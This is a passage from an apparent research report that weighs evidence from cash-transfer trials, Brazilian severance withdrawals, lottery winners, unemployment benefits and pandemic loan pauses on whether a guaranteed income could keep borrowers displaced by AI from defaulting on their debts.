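This premise has the best support from past evidence. Most of the households that Gerardi and colleagues classed as unable to pay were still up to date on their payments, or nearly so. Workers who lost their jobs to imports borrowed against their homes for years before many of them fell behind.

The scenario is hard to test because low delinquency today could mean that prime borrowers are fine, or that they are using up their savings. CitriniResearch suggests looking for rising home equity borrowing, retirement account withdrawals and card balances among people who are still paying their mortgages. Home equity lines grew by $23 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the largest rise since 2005, according to Kommersant's *Задолженность американцев по кредитным картам достигла рекордных $1,29 трлн* (2026).

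That is a weak sign of distress, however. Owners who took out mortgages when interest rates were very low have good reason to use a separate credit line instead of refinancing the whole debt at today's rates. It is also unclear from the total whether the new borrowers work in exposed occupations. If savings last only two or three quarters, as in the scenario, widespread displacement among prime borrowers should soon become visible.

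#### Buyers who have lost income too

Lower interest rates could offset part of the fall in demand for homes. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2%. If mortgage rates fell by the same amount, from 6.5% to 5.4%, a buyer with unchanged pay could borrow about $450,000 instead of $400,000 for the same monthly payment. This would help house prices only where enough people still had secure incomes.

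American households' debt burden is also lighter than it was before the last crisis. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) puts household debt at 66% of GDP, down from a peak of about 98% in 2008, and debt payments at 11% of income, down from 16%. If payments stayed the same, total household income would have to fall by about 31% to bring them back to 16% of income.

Furman, however, analyses a bust in AI investment that causes large losses for investors, whereas displacement would come from AI working very well. His averages are also a poor guide to particular households, since some could lose most of their pay while total income held up. Debt relative to GDP could be misleading too, because if AI raised output while wages fell, the ratio would improve just as borrowers became less able to pay.

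Furman finds it reassuring that investors are nervous about AI companies' debts and charge high interest rates on the weakest of them, because financial crises tend to start with assets that everybody considers safe. That reasoning may even count against complacency about prime mortgages, since few lenders worry about a borrower with a high income and a credit score of 780.

### Where exposed borrowers live

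If exposed borrowers live close together, the problem might not show up in national figures for some time. Suppose a city has 2% of the country's mortgages and a fifth of them become delinquent. The national delinquency rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, while the city would have a severe housing slump. Owners who had lost their jobs would be trying to sell at the same time, so even neighbours with secure jobs would lose home equity.

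Lenders' records of borrowers' occupations are often too incomplete to measure this risk. Anderson and Kogler, writing for the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, recommend using the property's location instead. They are most concerned about mortgages without an outside guarantee or insurance, because the lender or investor bears the whole loss. RiskSpan sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the point about missing occupation data is sound.

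A borrower's location is a rough substitute for their occupation. A city full of software companies also has nurses and electricians, and a programmer who works from home may live hundreds of miles from the employer. A lender that cut back lending across an entire city would refuse many people whose jobs were safe, and could push down house prices there.

### Jobs and missed payments up to late 2026

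US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when the scenario appeared, but hiring had stalled and employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month.

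Companies' explanations for layoffs are an imperfect guide to AI's effect on jobs. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, and a firm that stops hiring announces no layoffs. In Pizzolato (2026), *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, the finance professor Tania Babina says there is no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs.

Payroll records suggest that AI is affecting people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. After controlling for shocks to particular firms, it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady, and employers adjusted mainly the number of jobs rather than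 pay. The Bank of Canada sees little sign of a large effect on the overall labour market, but finds that AI appears to be making it harder for some Canadians to find work in the most exposed occupations.

If AI continued to displace mainly workers aged 22 to 25, student loans would go bad before prime mortgages. Few people that age have a mortgage, but many have student loans. Fewer young people would also qualify for a first mortgage, while their older colleagues kept paying theirs. That could change quickly if AI began to replace experienced staff as well.

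The borrowers now missing payments mostly earn less than the high earners in the scenario. Low-income and young borrowers drove the rise in delinquency to 4.8% of household debt at the end of 2025, then the highest since 2017, according to Bloomberg's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026). The New York Fed's *CDIAC Regional Economic Presentation* (2026) found mortgage delinquencies rising fastest in lower-income areas and in regions with weakening labour markets. The Philadelphia Fed's *Is Household Financial Health Improving?* adjusted for changes in who borrows and still found a growing risk of delinquency, particularly among people with low to moderate incomes.

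Bragg (2026) reports in *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* that 10.3% of credit card balances in the poorest neighbourhoods became seriously delinquent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 4.4% in the richest. Borrowers under 30 had the highest rate of any age group. During the pandemic, lenders gave a growing share of new cards to people with lower incomes and credit scores, and Derby reports that those accounts are now showing more distress. This is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern than the fall in entry-level jobs.

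No credit bureau or central bank appears to have published a study that matches borrowers' exposure to AI with their missed payments. *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, New York Fed, 2026) comes closest with its data on neighbourhoods, but a neighbourhood's income is a poor measure of its residents' exposure. The gap in credit card delinquency between rich and poor neighbourhoods has widened since 2022, whereas it would probably be narrowing if AI were already causing widespread default among well-paid workers.

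## What cash payments did to recipients' debts and defaults

Several American trials have tested guaranteed incomes by paying one randomly chosen group and comparing it with another that got little or nothing. In one trial that followed people's credit records, $1,000 a month for three years produced no clear change in missed payments, bankruptcies or total debt. Regular payments should reduce default if most borrowers default because they have run out of money, as the evidence on mortgages suggests. But recipients got the money on top of whatever they earned, so the results may not hold if payments replace wages.

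### The OpenResearch trial

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the financial results of a trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch. Two non-profit partners recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants could spend the money on anything and knew when the payments would stop.

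The larger payment was worth about 40% of the average household's income, which was just under $30,000 a year. The median household had about $800 in financial assets, and fewer than 40% of households could have paid an unexpected bill of $400.

The researchers linked 84% of participants, with their permission, to their records at Experian, a national credit bureau. This makes the trial unusually useful for questions about lending, because people often misremember what they owe and lenders rely on these records. The debt and net worth figures below also use survey answers. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data.

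| Outcome | Average in the $50 group | Effect of the larger payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 630 | +6 points | +1 to +11 points |
| Total credit limit | $8,342 | +$607 | −$343 to +$1,558 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 56% | No change | −3 to +3 points |
| Any delinquency in past six months | 13% | −1 point | About −3 to +1 points |
| Balance past due | $2,748 | +$20 | −$389 to +$430 |
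| Total debt | $41,100 | +$1,800 | −$1,900 to +$5,500 |
| Debt excluding mortgages | $26,000 | +$500 | −$1,500 to +$2,500 |
| Required monthly debt payments | $454 | +$50 | +$3 to +$97 |
| Net worth | About $39,000 | −$1,000 | −$7,700 to +$5,700 |

Only the effects on credit scores and required monthly payments have confidence intervals that exclude zero. When researchers test many outcomes, a few are likely to look significant by chance. After Bartik and colleagues corrected for this, the rise in credit scores was significant only at the 10% level, and the rise in required payments just missed that level.

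A gain of six points is small, roughly a sixteenth of the initial drop that De Giorgi and Naguib found after a serious delinquency.

The delinquency result does not show that the payments had no effect. The interval includes a fall of about three percentage points, nearly a quarter of the delinquency rate in the $50 group, which lenders would welcome. The trial does rule out the much larger fall that one might expect if a shortage of cash caused most missed payments and $1,000 a month were enough to end that shortage.

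Bankruptcies and foreclosures were too rare for the trial to show much about how the payments affected them. About 1% of the $50 group had gone bankrupt in the previous two years, and almost nobody was in foreclosure. At that rate, the roughly 860 recipients with linked records would have had about nine bankruptcies, so even a halving would be hard to tell from chance.

### Whether access to credit improved

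The people who ran the trial describe its effect on access to credit in two ways, using the same numbers. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports "small gains in credit access", while the paper's introduction calls access "broadly unchanged". *Key Findings* counts both the significant rise in credit scores and a 7% rise in credit limits, which it acknowledges was not statistically significant. The introduction gives more weight to the lack of a clear change in limits. Later, the paper also describes the gains as real on average but relatively small.

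Recipients' access to credit seems to have stayed broadly unchanged. The researchers' main measure of access, which combined total and unused credit limits, rose by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. They treated the credit score as a secondary measure. A higher score may help someone get a loan later, but lenders had not clearly offered recipients more credit by the end of the trial. The number of credit applications per account, their rough guide to approval rates, did not change either.

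### Where the money went

Recipients did not use much of the money to pay off debt. Households' measured spending rose by $310 a month, more than half of it on food, rent and cars, and they earned about $210 a month less. For every extra dollar they received, they added about 3 cents to their savings and took on 5 cents of new debt. Another 47 cents do not appear in the surveys. Bartik and colleagues think most of this was spending that people forgot to report, a common problem in such surveys.

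Part of the new borrowing was for cars. Car loan balances rose by about $800, or 17%, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Extra income can help a household afford a deposit and monthly instalments, so the household may reasonably borrow more.

The payments reduced month-to-month variation in recipients' spending by about 20%. Recipients also felt financially healthier in the first two years, but that improvement had vanished by the third. The estimated effect on net worth was a gain of about $1,000 in the second year and a loss of about $2,800 in the third. These yearly estimates are very imprecise, but they would fit a pattern of people saving a little and then using it up before the payments ended.

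Even if a shortage of cash causes most defaults, missed payments might not have fallen much for several reasons. In any six months, 87% of the comparison group had no delinquency for the money to prevent. Old unpaid debts can stay on an American credit record for up to seven years, so someone who now pays every bill on time may still have a past-due balance from before the trial. Recipients also spread the money over many needs. A household that moves to a better flat and buys a more reliable car is better off but also has higher bills.

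The average recipient's required debt payments had risen by $50 a month, and the higher bills would continue after the $1,000 cash payments stopped. Bartik and colleagues leave open whether recipients could then keep up with their debt payments.

### The Compton trial

A smaller payment in California had different effects on spending and possibly on debt. In *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*, Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied 2,097 low-income households in Compton, in Los Angeles County. They randomly chose 695 to receive payments for two years and used the other 1,402 for comparison. The payments ranged from $300 to $600 a month, depending on the number of children, and averaged roughly $500. About half of the recipients were paid twice a month and the rest once a quarter.

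Eighteen months after the payments began, recipients' monthly household income, excluding the payments, was $333 (about 10%) lower than the comparison group's. Incomes had risen in both groups as the economy reopened after the pandemic, but less among recipients. Average working hours hardly differed. Including the payments, recipients had only $92 a month more than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

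Recipients also spent $302 less a month, excluding large purchases such as cars. If they had slightly more income and spent less, they must have saved the difference, repaid debt or bought something large. Their debts other than housing loans averaged $2,190 less than the comparison group's, a difference of about 11%. The 95% interval runs from about $5,300 lower to about $900 higher, so this is only suggestive evidence of debt repayment.

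An extra $92 of income and $302 less spending would leave a household with $394 more a month, or $7,092 over 18 months. Recipients' assets net of debts were only $2,498 higher, about a third of that, and this estimate was not statistically significant. The differences in income and spending may have been smaller in the earlier months, or people may have reported them inaccurately.

Debt varied most clearly with how often people received the money. Households paid twice a month owed $1,074 less on credit cards than the comparison group, which owed $4,449 on average. Those paid quarterly owed about $214 more, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Card bills and car loan instalments fall due every month, so a household that gets a quarter's money at once may have spent it before the later bills arrive. A government that wanted a guaranteed income to help people keep up with their debts would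 probably do better to pay it often.

This finding calls for some caution because Balakrishnan and colleagues did not specify it in advance as one of their main tests. Households paid twice a month also had $469 less in cash and investments and reported owning cars worth more, so they may partly have been shifting wealth from one form to another rather than becoming better off.

This trial has weaker data on debt than OpenResearch's trial does. Only 51% of households answered the survey, although the rate was similar among recipients and the comparison group. Too few people let the researchers use their administrative records, so the trial cannot show whether credit scores rose or lenders recorded fewer missed payments. Recipients thought they were much less likely to be evicted, but an index of financial security that included paying all one's bills hardly changed.

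The two trials' findings on debt are more compatible than their headline results suggest. OpenResearch's interval for debt excluding mortgages runs from a fall of $1,500 to a rise of $2,500, and Compton's from a fall of $5,300 to a rise of $900. Both intervals are consistent with a small rise or a small fall in debt.

Other American trials have also had mixed results. As Balakrishnan and colleagues summarise them, Jacob and colleagues found that a single payment of $1,000 may have reduced debt, but the change was not statistically significant. Jaroszewicz and colleagues found that debt rose after single payments of $500 or $2,000. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, payments of up to $400 a month for nine months eased financial distress. In Stockton, California, a two-year trial made incomes steadier until the pandemic began, after which most of its effects faded.

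### Cash now and lifetime wealth

A payment can change borrowing by giving people cash to use now, which economists call liquidity, and by making them richer over their lifetimes. These could have opposite effects on debt, because someone with a pressing bill may use the cash to pay it, while someone who feels richer may borrow to buy a car. A guaranteed income paid to a person with a job does both, so it is hard to tell from the trials which effect matters more.

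*Liquidity or Wealth?* (Brunelli, Martins and Carvalho, 2025), a working paper from the Central Bank of Brazil, tried to separate the effects of liquidity from those of wealth. Brazilian employers pay 8% of each formal worker's wage into a severance fund, which workers can normally use only in certain circumstances, such as retiring or buying a home. In December 2016 the government unexpectedly announced that workers could empty their accounts from certain past jobs. About 26 million people, or 30% of the labour force, withdrew an average of $523 each between March and July 2017.

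The money was workers' own savings, not a gift or a guaranteed income, but its release still made them richer because the fund paid so little interest. Suppose a worker had $500 in the fund and 23 years until retirement. The fund had been losing about 2% a year after inflation, so the $500 would have shrunk to about $314 in today's money by retirement. If the worker could earn 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, $102 invested today would grow to the same amount. The locked account was therefore worth only $102, and its release made the worker $398 richer. Brunelli and colleagues call the $102 the liquidity part and the $398 the wealth part. On average, they attribute about four fifths of the money to the wealth part.

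#### Who repaid and who fell behind

The researchers used Brazil's national credit register to compare workers who withdrew money with similar workers who had no eligible account. They followed both groups until May 2018 and classed workers as constrained if their debts were large relative to their credit limits.

The most constrained quarter of workers cut their debts quickly. Six months after the announcement, they owed 62 cents less for every dollar they withdrew, though later estimates were around 40 cents and not statistically significant. The evidence that they defaulted less is weaker. Their balances in default fell by about 12% and their balances 15 to 90 days late by about 20%, but neither fall was statistically significant.

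Among the least constrained quarter, balances in default rose by about 50% and balances 15 to 90 days late rose by about 75%. Both increases were highly statistically significant. This group also seems to have borrowed more, particularly for homes and vehicles, though that estimate is imprecise. The percentages may exaggerate the danger to lenders, since people with little debt probably started with small balances in default.

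Across all workers, balances in default rose by 18% and balances 15 to 90 days late by 33%. Balances 15 to 90 days late were already 12% higher between the announcement and the date workers could first withdraw money, apparently because workers put off instalments when they expected cash. A government that announced a guaranteed income months before the first payment might see a similar rise in late payments.

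#### How far the two parts can be separated

Constrained workers cut their debts by 66 cents for each dollar of the wealth part, and did not significantly reduce them in response to the liquidity part. The least constrained workers cut their debts by 82 cents for each dollar of liquidity and increased them by 55 cents for each dollar of wealth, though the 55-cent figure is only weakly significant. These results do not fit a simple split in which constrained workers respond to liquidity and the others to wealth.

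For one of the least constrained workers, a $100 withdrawal would typically consist of $20 of liquidity and $80 of wealth. The estimates imply that the worker would repay about $16 of debt because of the liquidity and borrow $44 because of the wealth, ending up $28 further in debt.

The method's comparison between liquidity and wealth is largely a comparison between older and younger workers, which is an important weakness. Everybody received cash, and the share that counts as wealth depends almost entirely on how many years the worker has until retirement. When Brunelli and colleagues divided workers at age 50, the older ones steadily reduced their debts, while the younger ones reduced them at first and then borrowed more. This fits the researchers' explanation, but younger people might also be more likely to put any windfall towards a car or a home.

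Interest rates also limit the comparison with other countries. Overdue card debt in Brazil carried interest of 498% a year at the time, so workers saved a great deal by paying it off. American card holders paying 21% would save much less, and might repay less.

The distinction still helps in thinking about displacement. A person who loses a $30,000 wage and receives a guaranteed income of $12,000 has cash coming in but is much poorer over a lifetime, so should have little reason to borrow much more. Someone who keeps a $90,000 job and receives the same $12,000 is richer. If a government paid a universal basic income, the extra borrowing seen among the less constrained Brazilians would be more likely among people who kept their wages.

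### Lottery prizes and bankruptcy

Lottery winners can receive much more money than these trials provided, though in a single payment. In *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (2011), Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba compared people who won between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Florida Lottery with people who won small prizes. Prize size depends on chance, so the groups should otherwise be similar. They found that the large prizes postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it.

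In a 2008 draft, Hankins and colleagues matched lottery winners from 1993 to 2002 to bankruptcy records. Nearly 2,000 of the almost 35,000 winners in the sample, or almost 6%, went bankrupt within five years of winning, according to Innovations Report's *Research Looks at Financial Consequences of Winning the Lottery*. Larger winners were less likely than small winners to file for bankruptcy soon after their win but 50% more likely to file three to five years after it, Vanderbilt University (2009) reported.

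A simple example shows how these results fit together. Suppose that out of every 100 small winners, three go bankrupt in the first two years and three more in the next three. If large winners are 50% more likely to file in the later period, 4.5 out of every 100 will do so. For their five-year total to stay at six, only 1.5 can have filed in the first two years, so the prize has halved early bankruptcies.

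According to Vanderbilt University's account, the winners of larger prizes also had not paid off their debts or built up equity in their assets. But bankruptcy records cover only the finances of people who file, so they provide little information about winners who paid off their debts and never filed.

The Florida winners may have spent most of their prizes within a few years. Bartik and colleagues cite evidence that Norwegian lottery winners spent about 58% of their prizes in the first year and around 85% by the third. At that pace, someone who won $100,000 would have about $15,000 left after three years, when Florida winners of larger prizes were becoming more likely to go bankrupt.

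The Florida lottery results are consistent with Indarte's finding that lower mortgage payments strongly reduce bankruptcy filings, because lower payments help a household every month, while a lottery prize comes once. The Florida results are therefore a stronger warning about one-off payments than about a guaranteed income, since people can't spend next year's income today unless somebody will lend against it.

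### What would change in a world with fewer wages

The trials differ in several ways from a guaranteed income paid after AI had displaced wages, and these differences would not all shift the results in the same direction.

#### Permanent payments

A permanent income would probably lead to more borrowing than a temporary one. At an interest rate of 5%, $1,000 a month for three years is worth about $33,000 today, while the same payment forever is worth $240,000. People who received the permanent payment on top of secure wages would feel much richer and could take on larger homes and longer loans. But they would not face the sudden loss of income that OpenResearch's recipients faced in October 2023, so the effect on default is harder to predict than the effect on debt.

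#### Payments to everyone

The trials reached too few people to affect rents, wages or house prices. If a whole country received a guaranteed income, landlords might raise rents where housing was scarce, leaving tenants with less to put towards their debts. But recipients' spending would support other people's jobs, and steadier demand for homes would reduce lenders' losses on mortgages. The effects would also depend on how the government raised the money.

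The Brazilian release is the closest of these cases to a national programme, since workers received cash worth 0.7% of the country's annual output. Brunelli and colleagues checked whether workers who received nothing changed their borrowing in areas with many withdrawals. They found no clear sign of large effects, but their estimates were too uncertain to settle the question. A one-time payment is also a weak test of how monthly payments would affect rents.

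#### Lenders' response

Lenders had no reason to redesign their underwriting for fewer than 2,000 recipients whose payments would soon end. If a guaranteed income became permanent and widespread, lenders could count it in debt-to-income ratios, and recipients could presumably borrow more than people did in the trials. This would help people cover temporary shortfalls, but it could also lead more of them to take on new loans and then fall behind, as the less constrained Brazilians did. Debt hardly changed in the trials, but it would probably rise more if lenders adapted.

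#### Pandemic relief

Both the OpenResearch and Compton trials took place while the US government was giving households unusual help, including stimulus cheques, an expanded child tax credit and a pause in payments on most federal student loans. Because this relief was available to both recipients and the control group, there were fewer missed bills for an extra payment to prevent. In Compton, families with children who did not receive the expanded tax credit reduced their non-housing debt by about $6,200, although the difference between them and families who did receive it could be due to chance. In ordinary times, the same payments might reduce delinquency somewhat more.

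#### Borrowers with mortgages

These studies contain little information about mortgages, the largest part of household debt. About four fifths of OpenResearch's participants were renters, Balakrishnan and colleagues left housing loans out of their main measure of debt, and Brunelli and colleagues excluded workers who already had a mortgage. Receiving $1,000 a month would help household A, the couple who owe $3,828 a month in housing costs and other debts, much less than it would help a young renter with a small card balance. Cash payments could therefore affect lenders' largest losses less than the trials suggest.

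#### Payments in place of wages

The largest difference is that the payments in the trials added to people's wages instead of replacing lost ones. A payment would probably prevent more defaults among people who had lost wages than it did in the trials, because more of them would be about to miss a bill. But default could still be far more common than it is today, since the payment might replace only part of their lost wages.

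How much it helped would depend on the size of the gap. Take household B, the renter who earns $3,000 a month, and suppose that rent, food, other essentials and debt payments come to $2,200. Ignoring taxes and other benefits, a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month would have these effects:

| Monthly wages | Shortfall without the payment | Shortfall with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | None | None |
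| $1,500 | $700 | None |
| $0 | $2,200 | $1,200 |

The household in the first row is like many people in the trials, who would have paid their bills anyway. In the second row, the payment prevents a default. In the third, it makes the household much less poor but may do little for its lenders, because most people buy food and pay rent before they pay a credit card bill.

OpenResearch interviewed one recipient who went through something like the second case. Her husband lost his job at the end of 2022, and until he found another, the family used the monthly $1,000 to pay the mortgage, paused some other bills and applied for food assistance. She thought they would probably have lost the house without the money, and she worried about what would happen when it stopped.

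## Whether payments that replace lost wages prevent default

The people in the cash trials mostly kept their wages. Unemployment insurance gives better evidence on replacement, because people receive it when a wage has stopped. That evidence bears on the main argument for expecting a guaranteed income to steady credit markets, which has four premises:

1. Most defaults follow a shortage of cash.
2. The payment is large enough, and lasts long enough, to fill the shortage.
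3. Lenders take the payment into account and go on lending.
4. Borrowers and lenders don't undo the gain, for example by taking on much more debt.

Mortgage and bankruptcy records support the first premise fairly well. Unemployment benefits differ enough between American states to allow some test of the second and third.

### Unemployment benefits and mortgages

Each US state sets its own maximum weekly unemployment benefit and the number of weeks a worker can collect it. In 2011 a laid-off worker could collect up to about $28,000 in Massachusetts but only $6,000 in Mississippi. In *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (2018), Hsu, Matsa and Melzer used differences like these, and how they changed over time, to estimate how benefits affect mortgage default. They concluded that the federal government's expansions of benefits during the Great Recession prevented more than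 1.3 million foreclosures.

An earlier version of the study, *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2014), used surveys of 64,922 households with mortgages between 1991 and 2010. It compared default rates among laid-off and employed homeowners in the same state and year, and checked whether the gap was smaller when unemployment benefits were higher. Employed homeowners don't receive these benefits, so their default rate should reflect everything else going on in the state. Without this comparison, generous benefits could appear to reduce default only because the states offering them were richer.

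A layoff raised the chance of missing a mortgage payment during the year by about 6.5 percentage points. Each extra $1,000 in a state's maximum unemployment benefit reduced that chance by about 0.25 points for laid-off homeowners and had no clear effect on employed ones. Many workers earn too little to reach the maximum, so raising it does nothing for them. Each extra $1,000 that a laid-off household could actually claim reduced the chance by 0.47 points, almost twice as much. If the effect stayed proportional, which is a big assumption, about $14,000 of extra benefits would cancel the whole effect of a layoff.

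Nearly all of the effect of regular benefits came from the quarter of households with $500 or less in savings outside retirement accounts. Benefits also helped people who owed at least 120% of their home's value and so had a strong reason to stop paying. Both results are consistent with people defaulting because they run out of cash.

Hsu and colleagues estimated the national effect by multiplying the effect per $1,000 by the average size of the federal extensions and by the share of households with a layoff. For 2009 this gave a 14.2% fall in delinquencies. They applied the same percentage to the 2.3 million foreclosures begun that year, which implies that about 332,000 more would have begun without the extensions. Their total for 2008 to 2012 was 1.4 million foreclosures prevented, which they revised to 1.3 million in the published version.

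The expansions of unemployment benefits cost about $250 billion, or nearly $180,000 for each foreclosure prevented. Preventing foreclosures would not justify that cost by itself, but the money also paid for unemployed people's food, rent and other expenses. Melzer cautions in the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018) that extending benefits would probably do less for housing in a milder downturn.

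### Benefits that rise with a state's wages

The method works only if benefits don't rise and fall with other things that help laid-off people pay their mortgages. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, argues that benefits do move with such things. In 2003, 32 states, counting Washington, DC, tied the maximum weekly benefit by law to the state's average wage, so benefits in those states rose automatically when wages did.

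Comparing laid-off homeowners with employed ones does not fully remove the effect of a strong economy, because a strong economy helps laid-off people more, perhaps by helping them find new jobs sooner. Kessler found that when a state's output per person was 10% higher, delinquency fell by about half a percentage point more among laid-off homeowners than among others. The apparent effect of benefits in the original comparison could therefore have reflected a better job market.

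Kessler reran the analysis using the original data and allowed state economic conditions to affect the two groups differently. The estimated effect of regular benefits shrank by 64%, and that of the federal extensions by 42%. Neither estimate was then statistically distinguishable from zero.

The new estimate for regular benefits is a fall of about 0.08 points per $1,000. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of roughly 0.34 points to a rise of 0.18, which includes both zero and the original estimate, so neither can be ruled out. Benefits and state economies move together so closely that, once the economy is accounted for, the data contain little independent information about the effect of benefits.

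Hsu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Reducing their estimate of 1.3 million prevented foreclosures in proportion to Kessler's estimate for the extensions would leave about 750,000, with a margin of error that includes zero. Benefits probably do prevent some defaults, because default responds strongly to cash in studies that don't rely on state benefit laws. But the 1.3 million figure is too unreliable for predicting the effect of a guaranteed income.

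### What lenders offered

If lenders expect benefits to prevent defaults, they should offer better terms to people who still have jobs but might lose them. The 2014 version tested this in two ways. For mortgages, it used each state's average interest rate on new home-purchase loans between 1978 and 2011. For home equity lines and credit cards, it used offers that American households received in the post between 2000 and 2011. A $3,600 increase in a state's maximum benefit went with these changes:

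| Kind of credit | Change in interest rate | Change in credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| New mortgages | −0.10 points | Not measured |
| Home equity lines | −0.32 points | Not measured |
| Credit cards, all households | −0.23 points | +$1,700 |
| Credit cards, income below $35,000 | −0.43 points | +$3,680 |

For credit cards, the changes were small and statistically insignificant among higher-income households. That makes sense if benefits matter most to people with few savings.

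This evidence is weaker than the evidence on missed payments. The card and home equity figures come from advertised offers of "up to" some amount, not from actual loans. The analysis also has no comparison group like the employed homeowners, because the same benefit rules apply to everyone in a state, so it relies on statistical controls to separate lenders' response to benefits from their response to a growing state economy. Kessler re-tested only delinquency, so nobody seems to have checked the lending results in the same way, and the abstract of the 2018 article no longer mentions them.

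The cut in card interest rates also looks a little too large. By the paper's estimates, $3,600 of extra benefits lowers mortgage delinquency by about 0.9 percentage points among households with a layoff. About 15% of households had a layoff in a given year, so the average fall across all households is only 0.13 points. Even if lenders lost the full balance on every delinquent loan, that would justify a rate cut of about 0.13 points, but card lenders seem to have cut rates by 0.23 points. Card debt may respond to benefits more than mortgages do, and poorer workers lose their jobs more often, which could help explain the gap. But part of the estimate could also reflect better local economies.

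Unemployment benefits may also keep lenders from cutting back during a downturn. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani found in 2016 that local economic shocks did less damage to jobs and earnings where benefits were more generous. They attribute this to fewer borrowers falling behind, which gives banks less reason to tighten their lending.

### Pandemic benefits

US unemployment reached almost 15% in the second quarter of 2020, yet delinquency fell. In Texas, 1.4 million people lost their jobs, and the share of mortgages recorded as at least 30 days late halved between February and June, as Perlmeter reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The government had expanded unemployment benefits, sent out stimulus cheques and let people pause many loan payments, so the fall in delinquency alone can't show which of these worked.

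*Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) separates the effect of expanded unemployment benefits from that of the federal payment pauses by focusing on car loans and credit cards, which the pauses did not cover. Before the pandemic, counties with one percentage point more unemployment had about 0.4 points more delinquency on car loans and 0.225 points more on cards. While the expanded benefits were in force, these differences were 50% smaller for car loans and 66% smaller for cards.

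The benefits were unusually generous. With a supplement of $600 a week, later $300, many low-paid workers received more than their old wages. Self-employed people and others who normally don't qualify could also claim.

In the summer of 2021, 26 states ended the unemployment benefit supplement early, mostly for political reasons, and the rest lost it in September. Within four months, the link between unemployment and delinquency had regained almost all of its lost strength for car loans and most of it for cards. This timing is the best evidence that replacing lost wages with cash kept people from falling behind on payments. Flamang and Kancherla estimate that the expanded benefits prevented about 59% of the months of delinquency that would otherwise have occurred on these loans.

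Several things could have inflated that figure. Many card and car lenders voluntarily let customers pause payments. People who had paused a mortgage or student loan also had more money for their other debts. The link between unemployment and delinquency usually strengthens in autumn, when most of the rebound came. Flamang and Kancherla report that their results survive seasonal adjustment, but when they compared each county with itself over time, benefits explained only about 60% of the link's earlier weakening.

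The programmes cost $674 billion, or about $8,900 for each month of delinquency prevented on a car loan or credit card, which is many times a typical monthly payment. Most of the money served purposes other than preventing delinquency, as it did in the expansions after 2008.

Ending benefits early also affected work. *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment?* found that unemployed people aged roughly 25 to 54 moved into jobs about two thirds faster afterwards, and that fewer households could meet their expenses without difficulty. Other researchers found a smaller effect on job-finding. But employers were hiring in 2021. If AI had removed the jobs, cutting benefits would still make it harder for people to pay their bills, but fewer of them could find work.

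### Paused payments

Unlike a benefit, a pause on loan payments provides no cash. It leaves the debt in place, but it goes only to people with debts, and the relief matches the payment due. *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) followed more than 20 million people in credit records. Between March 2020 and May 2021, over 70 million Americans obtained pauses on loans worth $2.3 trillion and skipped $86 billion of payments.

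Based on local unemployment and borrowers' credit profiles, mortgage default should have peaked at 6.8%, but it averaged less than 2%. Across states, each $100 of paused payments was associated with about $70 less delinquency than predicted, compared with about $30 for each $1,000 of stimulus cheques, unemployment benefits and loans to small firms. Among these other kinds of relief, unemployment benefits were most closely linked to fewer delinquencies, while stimulus cheques were not linked to fewer delinquencies.

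Pauses therefore look more than 20 times as effective per dollar as cash, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Lenders generally don't record a paused payment as late, so a pause removes a delinquency from the statistics almost by definition. Much of the cash also went to renters or people with little debt, who could not have added to mortgage delinquency.

A better test compares similar borrowers on either side of a loan-size limit. Mortgages just below the limit qualified for the government's payment pause, while those just above it did not. Cherry and colleagues found that the share of loans in a pause was 1.6 percentage points higher among the qualifying mortgages, and that default was 0.7 points further below its predicted level. That is roughly one fewer default for every two extra pauses, although the test still relies on recorded default.

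Borrowers were selective about requesting pauses. More than 90% of eligible borrowers never requested a mortgage pause, and over a fifth of people with a paused loan kept paying in full. About 55% of the relief, by dollar value, went to people with above-average incomes before the pandemic, who owed more and often earned too much to receive a stimulus cheque. Household A, the couple with a $400,000 mortgage, would have been in this group.

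### When the pauses ended

By May 2021, about three quarters of the borrowers who had paused their mortgage payments were no longer doing so. The rest were on course to postpone an average of $14,200 each, or 3.4 months of income. Cherry and colleagues calculated that spreading repayment over about 25 years would add only $90 to $120 to the monthly payment, whereas demanding the full amount at once would put many borrowers in default.

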